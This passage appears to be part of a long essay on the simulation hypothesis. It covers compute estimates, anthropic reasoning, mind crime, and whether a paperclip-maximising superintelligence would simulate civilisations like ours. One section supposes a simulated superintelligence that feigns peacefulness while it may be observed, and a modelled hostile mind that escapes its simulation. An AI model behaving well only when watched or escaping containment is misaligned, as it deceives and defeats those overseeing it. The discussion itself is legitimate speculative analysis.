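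Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, start from a theoretical limit of about 10^50 operations a second per kilogram of matter. A computer with the mass of a human brain, running at a billionth of that limit, could simulate 1.4 × 10^25 human brains in real time. An agent that controlled galaxies could therefore simulate each brain with a negligible share of its resources.

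However, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think Bostrom underestimates the computation needed to simulate the surroundings. He reasoned that human senses take in only about 10^8 bits a second, so supplying those bits adds little to the work of simulating the brain. They answer that this is only the size of the output, and a small output can still be hard to compute. Perfectly played chess, for example, has only three possible results (white wins, black wins or a draw), and nobody has worked out which is correct. The simulator similarly has to find the bits that keep everyone's observations consistent with each other and with the laws of physics.

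### What it would take to simulate the physics

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza worked out what a simulation would need if it computed the physics as well, in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025). The most information that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold is

2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Erasing one bit at temperature T uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza multiplied the two to find the least energy that would encode a whole system.

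Simulating the visible universe down to the Planck length, about 10^−33 cm, would take roughly 3 × 10^30 times as much energy as the universe contains. Simulating the Earth alone would take the energy released by converting all the stars of a globular cluster, and about as much again for every step forward in time.

Vazza then considered a coarser Earth. IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole, detects some of the very energetic neutrinos that pass through the planet. Their wavelength is about 10^−21 cm, so he took this as the coarsest resolution that would fit our observations. Encoding the planet at this resolution takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But the simulation would need time steps short enough to follow the neutrinos, more than 10^31 for each simulated second. Even a microscopic black hole, the fastest computer that known physics allows, would take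 between 14 million and 100 million years to simulate one second, and at least 3 million times the present age of the universe to simulate a century. If the simulator could ignore the neutrinos and use steps of 10^−20 seconds, about the shortest time anyone has measured, each simulated second would still take between 40 seconds and three hours.

Vazza's coarser Earth has about 10^51 bits, so simulating one second of it takes more than 10^82 operations. Simulating eight billion brains for one second takes about 10^27 operations at Bostrom's upper figure. The estimates differ by a factor of about 10^55, but both could be correct because they assume different levels of detail. Bostrom called simulating the universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible" and proposed leaving out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. At that level of detail, the simulation would generate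 occasional plausible events at the South Pole neutrino detector without tracking any neutrinos through the planet.

Edge and Brown (2026) made this objection in a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. Their accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, compares a simulation to a video game, which can show a car hitting a wall without modelling the wall's molecules. According to the essay, Vazza briefly considered a simulation of experience alone but thought its demands would soon grow to planetary size once the inhabitants shared a world and experimented in it. Edge and Brown call this an assertion without an argument. In a Mastodon post, Vazza (2026) stood by his conclusion and joked that the two sides could keep telling each other forever that they had missed the point.

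A simulator does have to keep shared experiments consistent. Two laboratories that measure the same sample must get readings that agree, and a chip that relies on quantum effects must work. The simulator can usually use the approximations human engineers use, but some effects seem too hard to simulate on ordinary, classical computers. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced technology, cites a 2017 result by Ringel and Kovrizhin that simulating one phenomenon related to the quantum Hall effect, which involves electrons in a strong magnetic field, would be exponentially difficult. The review suggests that our universe's apparent ability to produce such effects might be evidence against a simulation on classical computers.

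A simulator could avoid this problem by using quantum computers, which Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard assume can simulate our physics efficiently. If its physics is the same as ours, it could also do the experiment once in a real laboratory and copy the readings into every run.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that simulating our universe is logically impossible. It argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can derive, so any program would leave them out. Even if this is right, it rules out only complete simulations. A paperclip maximiser that wants to know what AI we build does not need those truths unless our decisions depend on them.

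### How much detail each question needs

The simulator can choose among many levels of fidelity. The table gives the approximate work for four of them, using Vazza's figures for particles and Bostrom's for brains. The third row assumes 10,000 people matter, and the last assumes a model that spends a thousand operations a day on each of a million quantities.

| What the simulator computes | Operations per simulated second | What it could find out | Conscious inhabitants |
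|---|---|---|---|
| Particles throughout the Earth | over 10^82 | how chemistry gives rise to life | yes, if a computer can produce consciousness |
| All 8 billion brains, with approximate surroundings | 10^24 to 10^27 | how a society argues, blunders and builds AI | yes, on the same condition |
| Key decision-makers, with everyone else simplified | 10^18 to 10^21 | what these people would do under given pressures | the decision-makers, and perhaps some of the others |
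| Aggregate statistics | about 10^4 | how fast technology spreads, or how often rivals race | no |

A simulator studying rival superintelligences can leave out individual particles, but it may need to model brains, because the result could depend on who persuades whom and on mistakes that nobody would think to put in a simpler model. Bostrom assumes that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced a brain's structure in enough detail, for instance down to individual synapses. On that assumption, the people in a simulation of all our brains would be conscious.

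A commenter on *Our Reality* proposed simulating only the key decision-makers in full, and guessed that 10^12 operations a second, or perhaps a hundred times that, would capture a person's decisions well enough, given how unsure the simulator must be about which species evolve. But it is hard to know in advance who matters. An obscure student may publish an idea that every laboratory later uses. The simulator could add detail to people as they become important, but then it has to invent a childhood and a personality for someone it had stored as a few lines in a table. If it invents them badly, the student's idea comes from the simulator rather than from the civilisation it is studying.

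It is unclear whether people simulated with less computation would be conscious. Turchin and colleagues consider the possibility that consciousness takes a lot of computing and does nothing useful, so most simulated people might lack it. They also mention the opposite view, that consciousness may be a side effect of the computation. If so, a program that works out in enough detail what a frightened person would do might unavoidably produce the fear too. Calculating aggregate statistics, such as birth rates, seems safe either way if it doesn't involve simulating individuals.

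A simulator can also vary how much detail it gives the surroundings. Bostrom imagines one that tracks what every inhabitant believes, notices when somebody is about to use an electron microscope, and fills in what they will see. If something goes wrong, it can edit the memory of whoever noticed, or go back a few seconds and try again. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe*, a 2026 preprint, argues that computing events only when observers require them would greatly reduce the computation needed.

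A simulator doing research has to be careful with such repairs, because editing an AI researcher's memory might change which AI gets built. Miller and Turchin therefore expect it to tolerate glitches only where they would not affect the outcome. They predict that someone working at OpenAI is less likely to notice or accept a real glitch than someone at the Against Malaria Foundation.

Adding detail on demand takes much more computation once the inhabitants have powerful computers of their own. Bostrom says that the simulator may have to represent our computers continuously, down to their logic elements, because we can check their results. A planet-sized computer could easily handle today's machines. But Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard point out that an inhabitant who used all the computing power in matter would force the simulator to supply that power. By their figures, simulating one kilogram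 of matter used in this way takes as much computation as simulating 10^34 brains. The simulator would notice any slowdown, but the inhabitants wouldn't, because their thoughts would slow down too.

In an early draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) suggested that simulators might end a run for this reason when its inhabitants were about to become posthuman. A newly built superintelligence would be the kind of inhabitant that turns a planet into computers, so even a simulator with nothing to fear from it would save a great deal of computation by stopping around then.

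### Whether a simpler model would do

Another commenter under *Our Reality* objected that engineers don't simulate cars or aircraft molecule by molecule. Regularities in the air around a wing let them treat it as a smooth fluid, which reduces the computation by many orders of magnitude. Simulating the Earth with all its butterflies would be similarly wasteful if the simulator only wanted to know what kind of AI humans would create. The simulator could use the same resources for vastly more runs of a simpler model, perhaps one with no conscious beings in it.

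This is right about the butterflies, but after the first several thousand runs, more runs add little, and they can't correct a biased model. When detailed runs take very little of the simulator's computing power, it should therefore add detail until the model's bias is small compared with other sources of error, such as the simulator's ignorance of how often each kind of planet occurs.

Engineers also have reasons to trust their simple models. The differences between molecules average out, and wind tunnel tests show where the models go wrong. Some differences between people average out as well, which is why an insurer can predict how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. But the type of AI that a civilisation builds first may depend on accidents that don't average out, and a young superintelligence has seen only one civilisation build an AI, which gives it little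 to test a simple model against. It might run a few thousand detailed simulations, check the simple model against them, and then rely on the simple model.

A defender of detailed simulation might reply that history is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what happens is to go through all the steps. One commenter under *Our Reality* thought this was why we exist. The usual example is Rule 30, a pattern studied by Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the term. It starts with one black cell in a row of white ones, and a simple rule determines each new row from the row above. Nobody knows a quick way to find the colour of the middle cell in the trillionth row. Yet about half of the middle cells counted so far are black.

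The simulator similarly wants to know how often civilisations produce each kind of superintelligence, and it may be able to find those frequencies without predicting any single case. Irreducibility also limits detailed simulation. If tiny accidents decide the outcome, a simulation of a real civilisation will go wrong unless its starting state is almost perfect, and nobody can measure a distant planet that precisely. The detailed simulation therefore also yields only frequencies, and a simpler model that gave the same frequencies would be just as useful.

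Irreducibility does make it harder to combine the two methods. Suppose the simulator runs a simple model from a huge number of starting points and a detailed one from 400 of them. If the two give different outcomes 1 per cent of the time, the 400 detailed runs are enough to correct the simple model to within half a percentage point, which would otherwise take 10,000 detailed runs. But this works only if the simple model can usually predict how a particular detailed run will end. If accidents matter so much that it does no better than a coin toss, the comparison saves nothing and the simulator has to do the 10,000 detailed runs. At Bostrom's upper figure, these use about a hundredth of a second of its planet's capacity.

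### Reasoning and observation

A simulator might also do without models of this kind. In his 2001 draft, Bostrom thought it fairly plausible that ancestor simulations would have negligible scientific value for posthumans, because posthumans would be so much more intelligent than we are. A superintelligence might work out from incentives alone, without simulating anyone, that groups racing to build the first AI are each tempted to neglect safety, and that the winner will often build an AI nobody can control. But this reasoning doesn't give a frequency, and in the earlier arming example, the simulator still has a use for simulations if it can't tell by reasoning whether more than one in five superintelligences is hostile.

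Observing real civilisations avoids the errors that a model of them could contain. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard mention that self-copying probes could search a galaxy in perhaps a few million years. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has probes throughout 100,000 galaxies, each galaxy produces one civilisation like ours every 10 billion years, and the stage just before superintelligence lasts 1,000 years. At any moment, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that a civilisation is at that stage. If the probes wait for a million years, they will see about ten civilisations reach it.

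With only ten cases, the error can be as large as 16 percentage points, so observation is a poor way to measure frequencies when civilisations are this rare. It would still expose a badly biased model, such as one in which 2 per cent of species build hostile superintelligences when six of the ten real species do.

The maximiser could get more cases by raising civilisations on real planets, as Matolcsi suggested for testing AIs. But each would take up a planet, possibly for billions of years, and would certainly contain living beings. Simulating a civilisation on a computer seems to require far fewer resources.

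### A superintelligence inside the computer

If the simulator lets a run continue until someone builds a superintelligence, it has a capable and possibly hostile mind in its computer. That mind can affect the outside world only through what the simulator learns from it, but the simulator started the run in order to learn from it. If the mind guesses that somebody is checking whether superintelligences are peaceful, it can behave peacefully for as long as it thinks it may be observed. If enough simulated superintelligences do this, the simulator may conclude that fewer than one in five of its neighbours is hostile, leave itself unarmed, and lose territory to those that are hostile.

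The simulator could limit the danger by recording very little information from each run. If it records only which of a thousand categories the simulated superintelligence falls into, it receives about 10 bits, too few to contain a persuasive argument or a computer virus. The superintelligence could still put itself in the wrong category. Ending the run earlier, as Miller and Turchin expect, prevents both problems. The simulator then needs an automatic way to tell when to stop, because at a million times normal speed a simulated day lasts less than a tenth of a second.

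Miller and Turchin add the diplomatic risk that real superintelligences might regard simulating minds like theirs as a hostile act. They would have some reason to, since a simulation accurate enough to predict a rival could also be used to practise fighting it.

*Modeling distant superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, warns AI developers about a related problem. An AI that thinks hard about alien civilisations may end up simulating a hostile superintelligence, which might then escape from the simulation. The AI might also come to believe that a distant simulator controls its surroundings, or give in to threats from a mind it has only modelled. The article recommends that the first advanced AI should not think about aliens at all, but admits that this would be awkward to arrange, since a capable AI would naturally consider them when trying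 to explain the Fermi paradox.

Paul Christiano was unconcerned, arguing in a comment on the article that the problem arises only if speculating about aliens is a far more effective way to develop powerful AI than anything else, which would mean that ordinary development was going extremely slowly. He also expected an AI with so much computing power to be thinking about how to think. Its safety would then depend on whether it judged its own robustness correctly, which its makers have to ensure anyway. He worried that if researchers raise concerns that sound crazy and turn out to be crazy, nobody will listen to their real concerns.

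Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, replied with a more specific case. An AI's makers might limit what it wants, so that it uses only a fraction of its abilities. If such an AI simulates a smaller, hostile mind without those limits, that mind may do things the AI itself would never try. Yudkowsky agreed that this wouldn't be high on his list of things to explain to sceptics.

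A paperclip maximiser that already controls many galaxies is in less danger than the AI in Yudkowsky's example. It doesn't have that AI's limits, has vastly more computing power than the mind it is simulating, and can stop the simulation at any time. A young superintelligence with little computing power to spare is in more danger, and it also has the most to learn from simulations. It therefore has a reason to start with models that contain no superintelligence.

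### Mind crime

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. An AI might, for example, create thousands of simulated people to study how they react to stress, then delete them. A survey of civilisations could do this on a huge scale. Ten thousand runs of eight billion people each would create 80 trillion people, who would live through wars and epidemics and cease to exist once the simulator had its answer.

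Moral objections would restrain only simulators that care about the beings they simulate, such as our descendants, an AI that shares humane values, or some aliens. Even they might disagree about what is wrong with simulating them. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that creating a human race is not clearly immoral, since we tend to think it very good that ours exists. A moral consensus would not be enough to prevent simulations unless someone could enforce it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard note that even occasional violations could produce a significant number of simulated people.

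A simulator with moral scruples can still do its research using statistical models, or simulated people detailed enough to make decisions but, it hopes, too simple to suffer. Agents without such scruples would therefore run a disproportionate share of the fully conscious simulations. An indifferent agent, though, would create conscious people only if consciousness came with the fidelity it wanted.

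Fear of punishment might restrain even an agent that doesn't care about the beings it simulates. Bostrom's 2001 draft already contained a form of this idea, known as anthropic capture, in which simulators behave better because they may themselves be simulated and punished for how they treat their own inhabitants. Suppose a humane method takes a paperclip maximiser a thousand times as much computing. Three million runs would then use 3,000 seconds of a planet's computing capacity instead of 3, still less than an hour. If the punishment could be losing a galaxy, even a very small chance of it makes the humane method worthwhile.

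The harder problem is finding a humane method that gives the right answer. War, illness and grief affect what people build, so a civilisation without them would be a poor guide to real ones. The simulator could replace the victims with actors, as in *Karma Tests*, if it knew how to make convincing ones that feel nothing. It would also have to work out what the unknown judges want. Some might object to suffering, others to creating people at all or to letting them die when the run ends. Superintelligences in neighbouring galaxies can't see inside its computers, so they could hold its simulations against it only if they could predict what it runs. Reputation gives the maximiser a reason to avoid pointless cruelty, but probably not to abandon research whose results it needs.

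### Whether suffering tells us who the simulator is

Miller and Turchin consider the suffering in our world some evidence that it wasn't simulated by beings who want to recreate their ancestors or be entertained, since many people would think it wrong to create such a world. This moral objection wouldn't deter a simulator that is a paperclip maximiser.

Suppose we begin by giving equal chances to a benevolent simulator, an indifferent one and none at all. If only one in ten benevolent simulators would allow this much suffering, but we would expect it in the other two cases, the chance of a benevolent simulator falls from 33 per cent to about 5. The other two chances rise to about 48 per cent each. So suffering can be strong evidence against a benevolent simulator without favouring an indifferent one over none.

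The figure of one in ten is disputable. A commenter under *Our Reality* thought that simulators could accept our suffering in order to avert a greater disaster, such as one caused by moral mistakes they hope to discover by watching us. Another suggested that a benevolent AI might recreate all of human history to resurrect the dead, and make up for their brief suffering with endless happiness. It might also simulate people in great pain many times and quickly end the pain in each simulation, so that anyone in such pain could expect it to stop soon. These motives are possible, but they excuse almost any amount of suffering, and the last is hard to reconcile with pain that goes on for years.

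Much of the suffering might also be fake, since many apparent people could be non-conscious, as Miller and Turchin themselves allow. When a commenter in the discussion raised this possibility, another participant replied that some of the suffering had to be real, because he was in chronic pain as he wrote. The commenter apologised and said that he couldn't take this at face value, since the other participant might not be conscious. On this view, people can be sure only of their own suffering. Someone with a mostly pleasant life could then reasonably think a benevolent simulator more likely than someone in constant pain does, although they live in the same world.

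## Which moments of history would be simulated, and whether our own position is evidence

The date at which we live might also be a clue, because we seem to be living shortly before somebody builds a superintelligence, which could be the most important event in history. Tallinn compared this to winning a lottery. Someone who wins at odds of one in 10^60, rather than one in ten, should assume that they have misunderstood the rules. He suggested that we may have misunderstood the rules of the universe, and that moments like ours could be common because superintelligences simulate them so often. Whether they would be common depends on how a simulator divides its computing power among the stages of history.

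### Computing shared pasts once

The superintelligence in Tallinn's talk is looking for minds worth talking to. Many of the candidates share most of their past, so it runs one history until a superintelligence appears, goes back one step, changes something and runs forward again. Then it goes back two steps and does the same. Programmers call this a tree search. Tallinn compared it to erasing the last frame of a video and rendering it differently, then doing the same with the last two frames, and so on.

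Suppose a history has ten stages, each of which can go two ways, so there are 1,024 possible endings. If the simulator ran each history separately from the beginning, it would compute 10,240 stages. In a tree search, it would compute two versions of the first stage, four of the second, and so on up to 1,024 of the tenth, for a total of 2,046.

The search also places most of the inhabitants near the end of a history. With separate histories, a tenth of the simulated stages are last stages. In the tree, just over half are last stages, and 88 per cent are among the last three. The share of last stages rises to two-thirds if each stage has three branches instead of two.

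Tree search is better suited to finding interesting minds than to the survey Miller and Turchin describe. A survey has to measure how often each kind of ending occurs, but endings that share a past tend to resemble each other. If each of the ten stages contributes equally to the variation in outcomes, the 1,024 endings are only about as informative as 10 independent histories, and an estimate near 50 per cent would have a typical error of about 16 percentage points. With the same computing, the simulator could run 204 separate histories and get an error of 3.5 points. The tree does better only if nearly all the variation arises late. If 99 per cent of it comes from the last stage, the tree's error is about 2.3 points. A simulator doing a survey should therefore let histories share only the stages that make little difference to which superintelligence results.

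### Spending runs where the outcome is in doubt

A commenter under *Our Reality* described another way to save runs, called importance sampling. The simulator makes small changes at many points in history. It soon moves on from points where the changes make no difference, and does more runs at those where they lead to very different outcomes.

The commenter's example was measuring how well a program plays poker. One could simulate 100 million hands, or start with 100,000 deals and play each out 100 times. In many of these deals the program has a hopeless hand and always folds, so further repeats would add nothing. One then plays the 10,000 deals whose results vary most another 1,000 times each. These two steps use only 20 million hands, and one can do the same for the cards that come next.

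Suppose half of civilisations have a 99 per cent chance of ending one way, and the other half are equally likely to end either of two ways. To get the most accurate estimate from a fixed number of runs, the simulator should give the second group about five times as many runs as the first. If it corrects for the uneven sampling, it needs about 31 per cent fewer runs than an equal split would need for the same accuracy.

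According to the commenter, the inhabitants of such runs should see coincidences decide events, and important events more often than unimportant ones. Someone in the discussion recalled joking about this when a bullet missed Donald Trump by half an inch. But such observations may be only weak evidence that we are simulated. In the example, five-sixths of the simulated civilisations are evenly balanced, compared with half of the real ones, so learning that our future is evenly balanced would raise the odds that we are simulated by a factor of only 1.7. Close calls are also easy to overcount, because we hear about a bullet that narrowly misses a presidential candidate but not about most other near misses.

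Another participant asked whether people who steer their world towards a predictable outcome would exist in fewer runs, and was told that they would. This would be true whether the outcome was good or bad, because the simulator is trying to reduce its own uncertainty.

### Whether we are at the end of a tree

Suppose we think we are equally likely to live in the ten-stage tree or in one of the separate histories, and then learn that we are in the last stage. Half of the people in the tree are in that stage, but only a tenth of the people in the separate histories are, so the odds shift to five to one in favour of the tree. In this way, living just before superintelligence could be evidence that we are simulated. However, we can observe only how advanced our civilisation is, not how many stages are left.

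Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in 2012, soon after Tallinn's talk. He used the self-indication assumption (SIA). Let N be the number of observers in one's own situation, X any other feature of the world, and P the probabilities before SIA adjusts them. Then

P_SIA(N = n and X = x) = n × P(N = n and X = x) / E(N),

where E(N) is the average value of N and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we already know N, the factor n is the same for every possible value of X, so it cancels out and SIA has no effect.

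Armstrong illustrated this with a population that starts at 3 and twice rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, with equal probability. The nine possible series each have a probability of 1/9 before the adjustment. For someone living at the middle step, SIA gives 4/27 to each series with 4 people at that step, 3/27 to each with 3, and 2/27 to each with 2.

If these people learn that the population starts and ends at 3, they should think there is a 4/9 chance that there are 4 of them now, instead of 1/3. But if they learn that there are 4 of them now, the next population is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5, because SIA doesn't change their predictions about what comes next once they know how many people are in their situation.

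He then compared five worlds. In the first, a tree search ends at our stage with eight civilisations. The second continues the same tree for one more stage. The third has the shape of the second, scaled down so that its total population matches the first. The fourth and fifth consist of separate histories. The fourth has as many civilisations at our stage as the first, and the fifth has the same total population as the first.

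The table assumes that each tree starts with one civilisation and doubles at every stage, and that the separate histories have four stages, of which ours is the last. It counts a civilisation once for every stage it goes through.

| World | Civilisations at our stage | Total over all stages | Relative weight from SIA | Probability if larger worlds start out less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tree, our stage is last | 8 | 15 | 1 | 34% |
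| 2. Tree with one more stage | 8 | 31 | 1 | 17% |
| 3. As 2, scaled down | 3.9 | 15 | 0.48 | 17% |
| 4. Separate histories, same number at our stage | 8 | 32 | 1 | 16% |
| 5. Separate histories, same total | 3.75 | 15 | 0.47 | 16% |

SIA gives the first, second and fourth worlds equal weight, so we can't use it to work out whether our stage is the last or whether we are in a tree at all. To favour the first world, Armstrong needed a suitable prior, the probability we give each world before the anthropic adjustment. His prior falls as the total population rises. In the last column, a world with twice the total starts out half as likely. This prior makes the first world the most likely, but with a probability of only 34 per cent.

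Even this isn't enough to support the tree. Superintelligences might simulate only people who live close to the end and use statistics for all earlier history. SIA favours such a world because it can contain many people like us without a large total population. Armstrong had to give worlds like this a very low prior probability to keep them from outweighing the others. Yet Miller and Turchin propose something close to this, since they think most of human history is probably fake. SIA therefore favours their simulator over Tallinn's.

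The same reasoning favours a superintelligence that simulates only humans even more, and one that simulates only you, over and over, more still. Armstrong noted that only an extremely low prior keeps this last possibility from dominating. Anyone who uses SIA to support Miller and Turchin's simulator therefore needs a reason independent of SIA for thinking that its prior isn't just as low.

### How close to the end we should be

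A participant in the discussion of Tallinn's talk raised another problem. If the search is as efficient as possible and the number of simulated people grows exponentially until a superintelligence appears, we should expect to be a fraction of a second away from that point. But we seem to be years or decades away.

How serious this is depends on how often the tree branches. If the number of branches doubles every T years, the share of simulated moments that are more than t years from the end is 2^(−t/T). If it doubles every decade, half of all moments are more than ten years from the end, so our position is not unusual. If it doubles every year, about 3 per cent are more than five years from the end. If it doubles every day, roughly one in 10^1,100 is more than ten years from the end.

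A simulator has little reason to branch every day, let alone every second, because two histories that separate one second before the end will usually produce the same superintelligence. Slower branching is enough to explain our date. If the number of branches doubles every decade, 99.9 per cent of simulated moments are in the last century before the end. So the objection rules out only a tree that branches extremely fast.

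The same participant asked how much computing the superintelligences would use on people like us, since they are presumably more interested in other superintelligences. If they keep each run going to talk to the superintelligence it produces, as Tallinn imagined, most simulated moments could come after our stage, and it would again be surprising to find ourselves this early. This problem doesn't arise if they stop each run before it produces a superintelligence, as Miller and Turchin expect.

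### What Miller and Turchin claim to explain

*Our Reality* lists many other observations that its thesis would explain. An observation supports the thesis only if it is more likely in such a simulation than under the alternatives. But a simulator that wants realistic results will try to show its inhabitants what real civilisations see. The better it does this, the less they can learn from their observations about whether they are simulated. They can tell only if the simulator makes a mistake or runs some kinds of civilisation more often than those kinds really occur.

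The silent sky is weak evidence that we are in a simulation. Miller and Turchin reason that we would be worth simulating only if no aliens were restricting what we do. But if Hanson and colleagues' model of grabby aliens is correct, real civilisations like ours also see a silent sky, so we would be about equally likely to see one in a simulation and in base reality.

Our early date is better evidence, because the simulator is assumed to run more early civilisations than late ones. If one in ten real civilisations arises as early as ours, and the simulator runs each of these eight times as often as each later one, 47 per cent of simulated civilisations are that early. Our date would then make the odds that we are simulated 4.7 times as high. It is less certain that we are early, since that depends partly on the disputed hard steps in evolution.

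Miller and Turchin explain humanity's race to build dangerous AI in the same way, by arguing that the simulator runs saner species less often. Competition can explain the race without a simulator. Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to the public, said their argument didn't change his view of how likely AI is to be aligned, because a superintelligence that shared its makers' values would have the same motive.

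Suffering, as discussed earlier, counts against a benevolent simulator but doesn't favour an indifferent one over base reality.

They count both complexity and simplicity in physics as evidence for their thesis. They argue that the world's complexity fits a simulator's need to model the real universe accurately, and that its simple mathematical laws fit a simulator's need to save computing. They admit that the second point conflicts with the first. If a complex world would make the thesis more likely, a simple one would have to make it less likely.

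We could avoid the contradiction by treating simple laws with complex results as one observation. But this combination may be less likely in a simulation than in base reality. One commenter pointed out that video games use complicated laws that are easy to compute, whereas our laws are simple but extremely hard to compute. For example, it can take about 10^15 numbers to describe just 50 particles that each have two possible quantum states. Another commenter would expect a simulator to design physics to suit its purpose, and considered our physics the main evidence against arguments like this one. This commenter added that if leaving out detail allows exponentially more simulations, we should find ourselves in the least detailed world that could contain conscious beings without being obviously fake.

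Others replied that a simulator could instead fill in details only when somebody looks. But then it wouldn't be computing most of the physics, so simple laws would save little computation. This reply therefore weakens the case against the thesis but also removes one of the points in its favour.

Miller and Turchin think the thesis also explains why they and their readers are unusually interested in superintelligence, and why most of them don't have one of the more exciting roles in its development. These claims are consistent because they compare their simulation with base reality in the first and with a game made for entertainment in the second. Still, people who read an essay about superintelligence on a forum devoted to the subject are likely to be interested in it whether or not they are simulated. Miller and Turchin also say the thesis explains why we are humans with some influence over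 AI and not conscious whales, but a whale couldn't have written or read the list.

Their prediction that glitches exist but won't affect how we develop AI is hard to test, because a lack of reported glitches wouldn't refute the thesis and a report of one would seem to support it.

Their boldest prediction is that the simulation will end or reset after humans lose control to a superintelligence or make sure they never build one. Nobody inside could record the end or reset, but if we pass that point and are still here, the prediction is wrong.

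### What we can assume

Most of these arguments use our scientific picture of the world to conclude that the world is simulated. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, discusses two objections to this. The first is that Bostrom's argument relies on estimates of how much computing an advanced civilisation would have, and on simulations that save work by leaving out things like the stars. But our evidence that the stars are real seems at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers, so it is unclear why we should trust only the evidence about computers. The other objection is that it is circular to use evidence from inside a simulation to judge the simulator's computers, a problem Turchin and colleagues tried to avoid.

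Carlsmith therefore prefers a version that needs no estimates of computing power. If nearly everyone with experiences broadly like ours is simulated, and nothing else we know makes us likely to be an exception, we should believe that we are simulated too. If there are 999,999 simulated people for each real one, our chance of being real is one in a million. If we think there is a 20 per cent chance that the world is like this, the chance that we are real people in such a world is at most one in 5 million.

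But this doesn't prove that we are simulated, because we could instead decide that a world with so many simulated people is much less likely than we thought. Carlsmith doesn't know how we should adjust our beliefs overall.

His argument may apply even when the simulated people look nothing like us. He imagines a government that promises to simulate only squid people, who will wrongly expect to simulate some other animal in turn. If there are a billion simulated civilisations for each real one, a human who hears this promise should still suspect that they are simulated. Before we consider that we are human, a world in which humans simulate squid people is no more likely than one in which some other animal simulates humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid people. So it wouldn't be safe to ignore a paperclip maximiser's survey just because most of the species in it seem unlike us.

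The choice of anthropic rule can also reverse the result. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) treats us as random members of some wider group of observers, so it favours worlds in which people like us are a large share of that group. Carlsmith points out that SSA may count against worlds full of simulations, because an advanced civilisation could contain far more citizens than simulated people.

For example, suppose one world contains only 100 billion people like us. A second contains the same 100 billion plus 10 trillion simulated people like us and a quadrillion citizens of an advanced civilisation. SIA favours the second world by about 100 to 1, because it contains about 100 times as many people like us. SSA favours the first by about 100 to 1, because people like us are only about 1 per cent of the second world's population. Carlsmith thinks SIA is the better rule, though he says it still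 has problems, especially in infinite worlds.

### Whether it matters for what we do

Armstrong doubted that probabilities mean anything in such problems, and thought that only decisions matter. Nesov, a commenter under *Our Reality*, took a similar view. He argued that we should ask which worlds our decisions affect, rather than how likely we are to be at a particular place in one of them. If one world contains many copies of someone, they jointly decide what happens there. Some of those copies may be irrelevant, just as it needn't matter to you if a stranger you will never meet is thinking about your behaviour. Nesov therefore considers the physical world his reality, even if most of his copies are in simulations.

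This makes sense if much more is at stake in base reality. Suppose a decision there determines whether 10^20 future people will ever live, while the same decision in a simulation affects only the 8 billion people in it. If there are a million simulations for each real civilisation, they contain 8 × 10^15 people in total, less than a ten-thousandth of the number at stake in base reality. Someone who cares about everyone equally should then act as if they were in base reality, even though they are almost certainly simulated.

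One reply was that a simulator studying possible civilisations may be running one that never existed, so the people in it may have no copies in base reality. For them, the simulation and its owners are the reality that matters. Their actions could still affect base reality through the simulator's conclusions, but they may not know which conclusions to hope for.

Miles thinks his policy would be almost the same whether or not he is in a simulation, because a simulation is most useful if it has the same physics as base reality. Tallinn gave two reasons for behaving as if the world were physical. First, the simulators presumably care about their results, so our actions influence their world. Second, some of our copies may be in a physical universe, where nobody is supervising the consequences. He quoted Michael Vassar's advice that everyone who thinks they are Napoleon should behave as if they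 were, in case they are right, even though most people who think so are in mental institutions.

These reasons apply best to people who want to influence the distant future. Someone who cares mainly about their own life could reasonably save less for old age if they thought the simulation would stop in five years. Carlsmith mentions writers who argue that the possibility of being simulated should make us more selfish or less concerned with the long term, but leaves the practical question open. A letter to the simulator is an exception even for people with unselfish aims, because it achieves nothing in base reality, which has no simulator to read it.

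## Whether the simulator would read messages from the beings it simulates

Miller and Turchin posted their letter to the simulator on LessWrong on 4 July 2025. They address it to the paperclip maximiser that they think runs our world, and accept that they can't change its final goal. They ask it to keep the simulation going and to improve human intelligence and knowledge as far as it considers safe. If it would like humans to start working for it, they would welcome a discreet but unmistakable sign, such as a large boost to their own wealth, health or intelligence. If it decides to end the simulation anyway, they ask for a painless end and a last hearing, for which it would tell humans its aims and the main facts about the universe, and raise their intelligence for long enough to write the best case they can. The rest of the letter gives reasons humans could be useful to it.

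The letter attracted little attention. A list of links under *Our Reality* shows it with 10 points, compared with 68 for a post that November about warning aliens of the AI we might create. One commenter wasn't convinced that a paperclip maximiser would run such a simulation, but admired the letter's audacity. Another had at first assumed that the maximiser wouldn't see the letter, because any resources used to read it couldn't be used for something else. This commenter still wrote in an informal tone, to make the comment more memorable and so more likely to reach the intended recipient.

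### Letters to an AI in the same world

Earlier messages to powerful machines were addressed to ones that humans hadn't built yet. J. Storrs Hall opened his 2007 book *Beyond AI* with a letter urging future AIs to keep their consciences, which would help them cooperate with one another. The artist George Widener makes complicated pictures out of digits that he thinks only a future AI will be able to solve, and hopes it will find humans entertaining enough to keep alive. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), first posted in November 2017, lists both among its forerunners. It gives about 40 arguments for sparing humans and is addressed to a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but isn't yet a superintelligence. Turchin expected such an AI to read what people have written about AI before it took an interest in unrelated subjects such as the biology of flowers.

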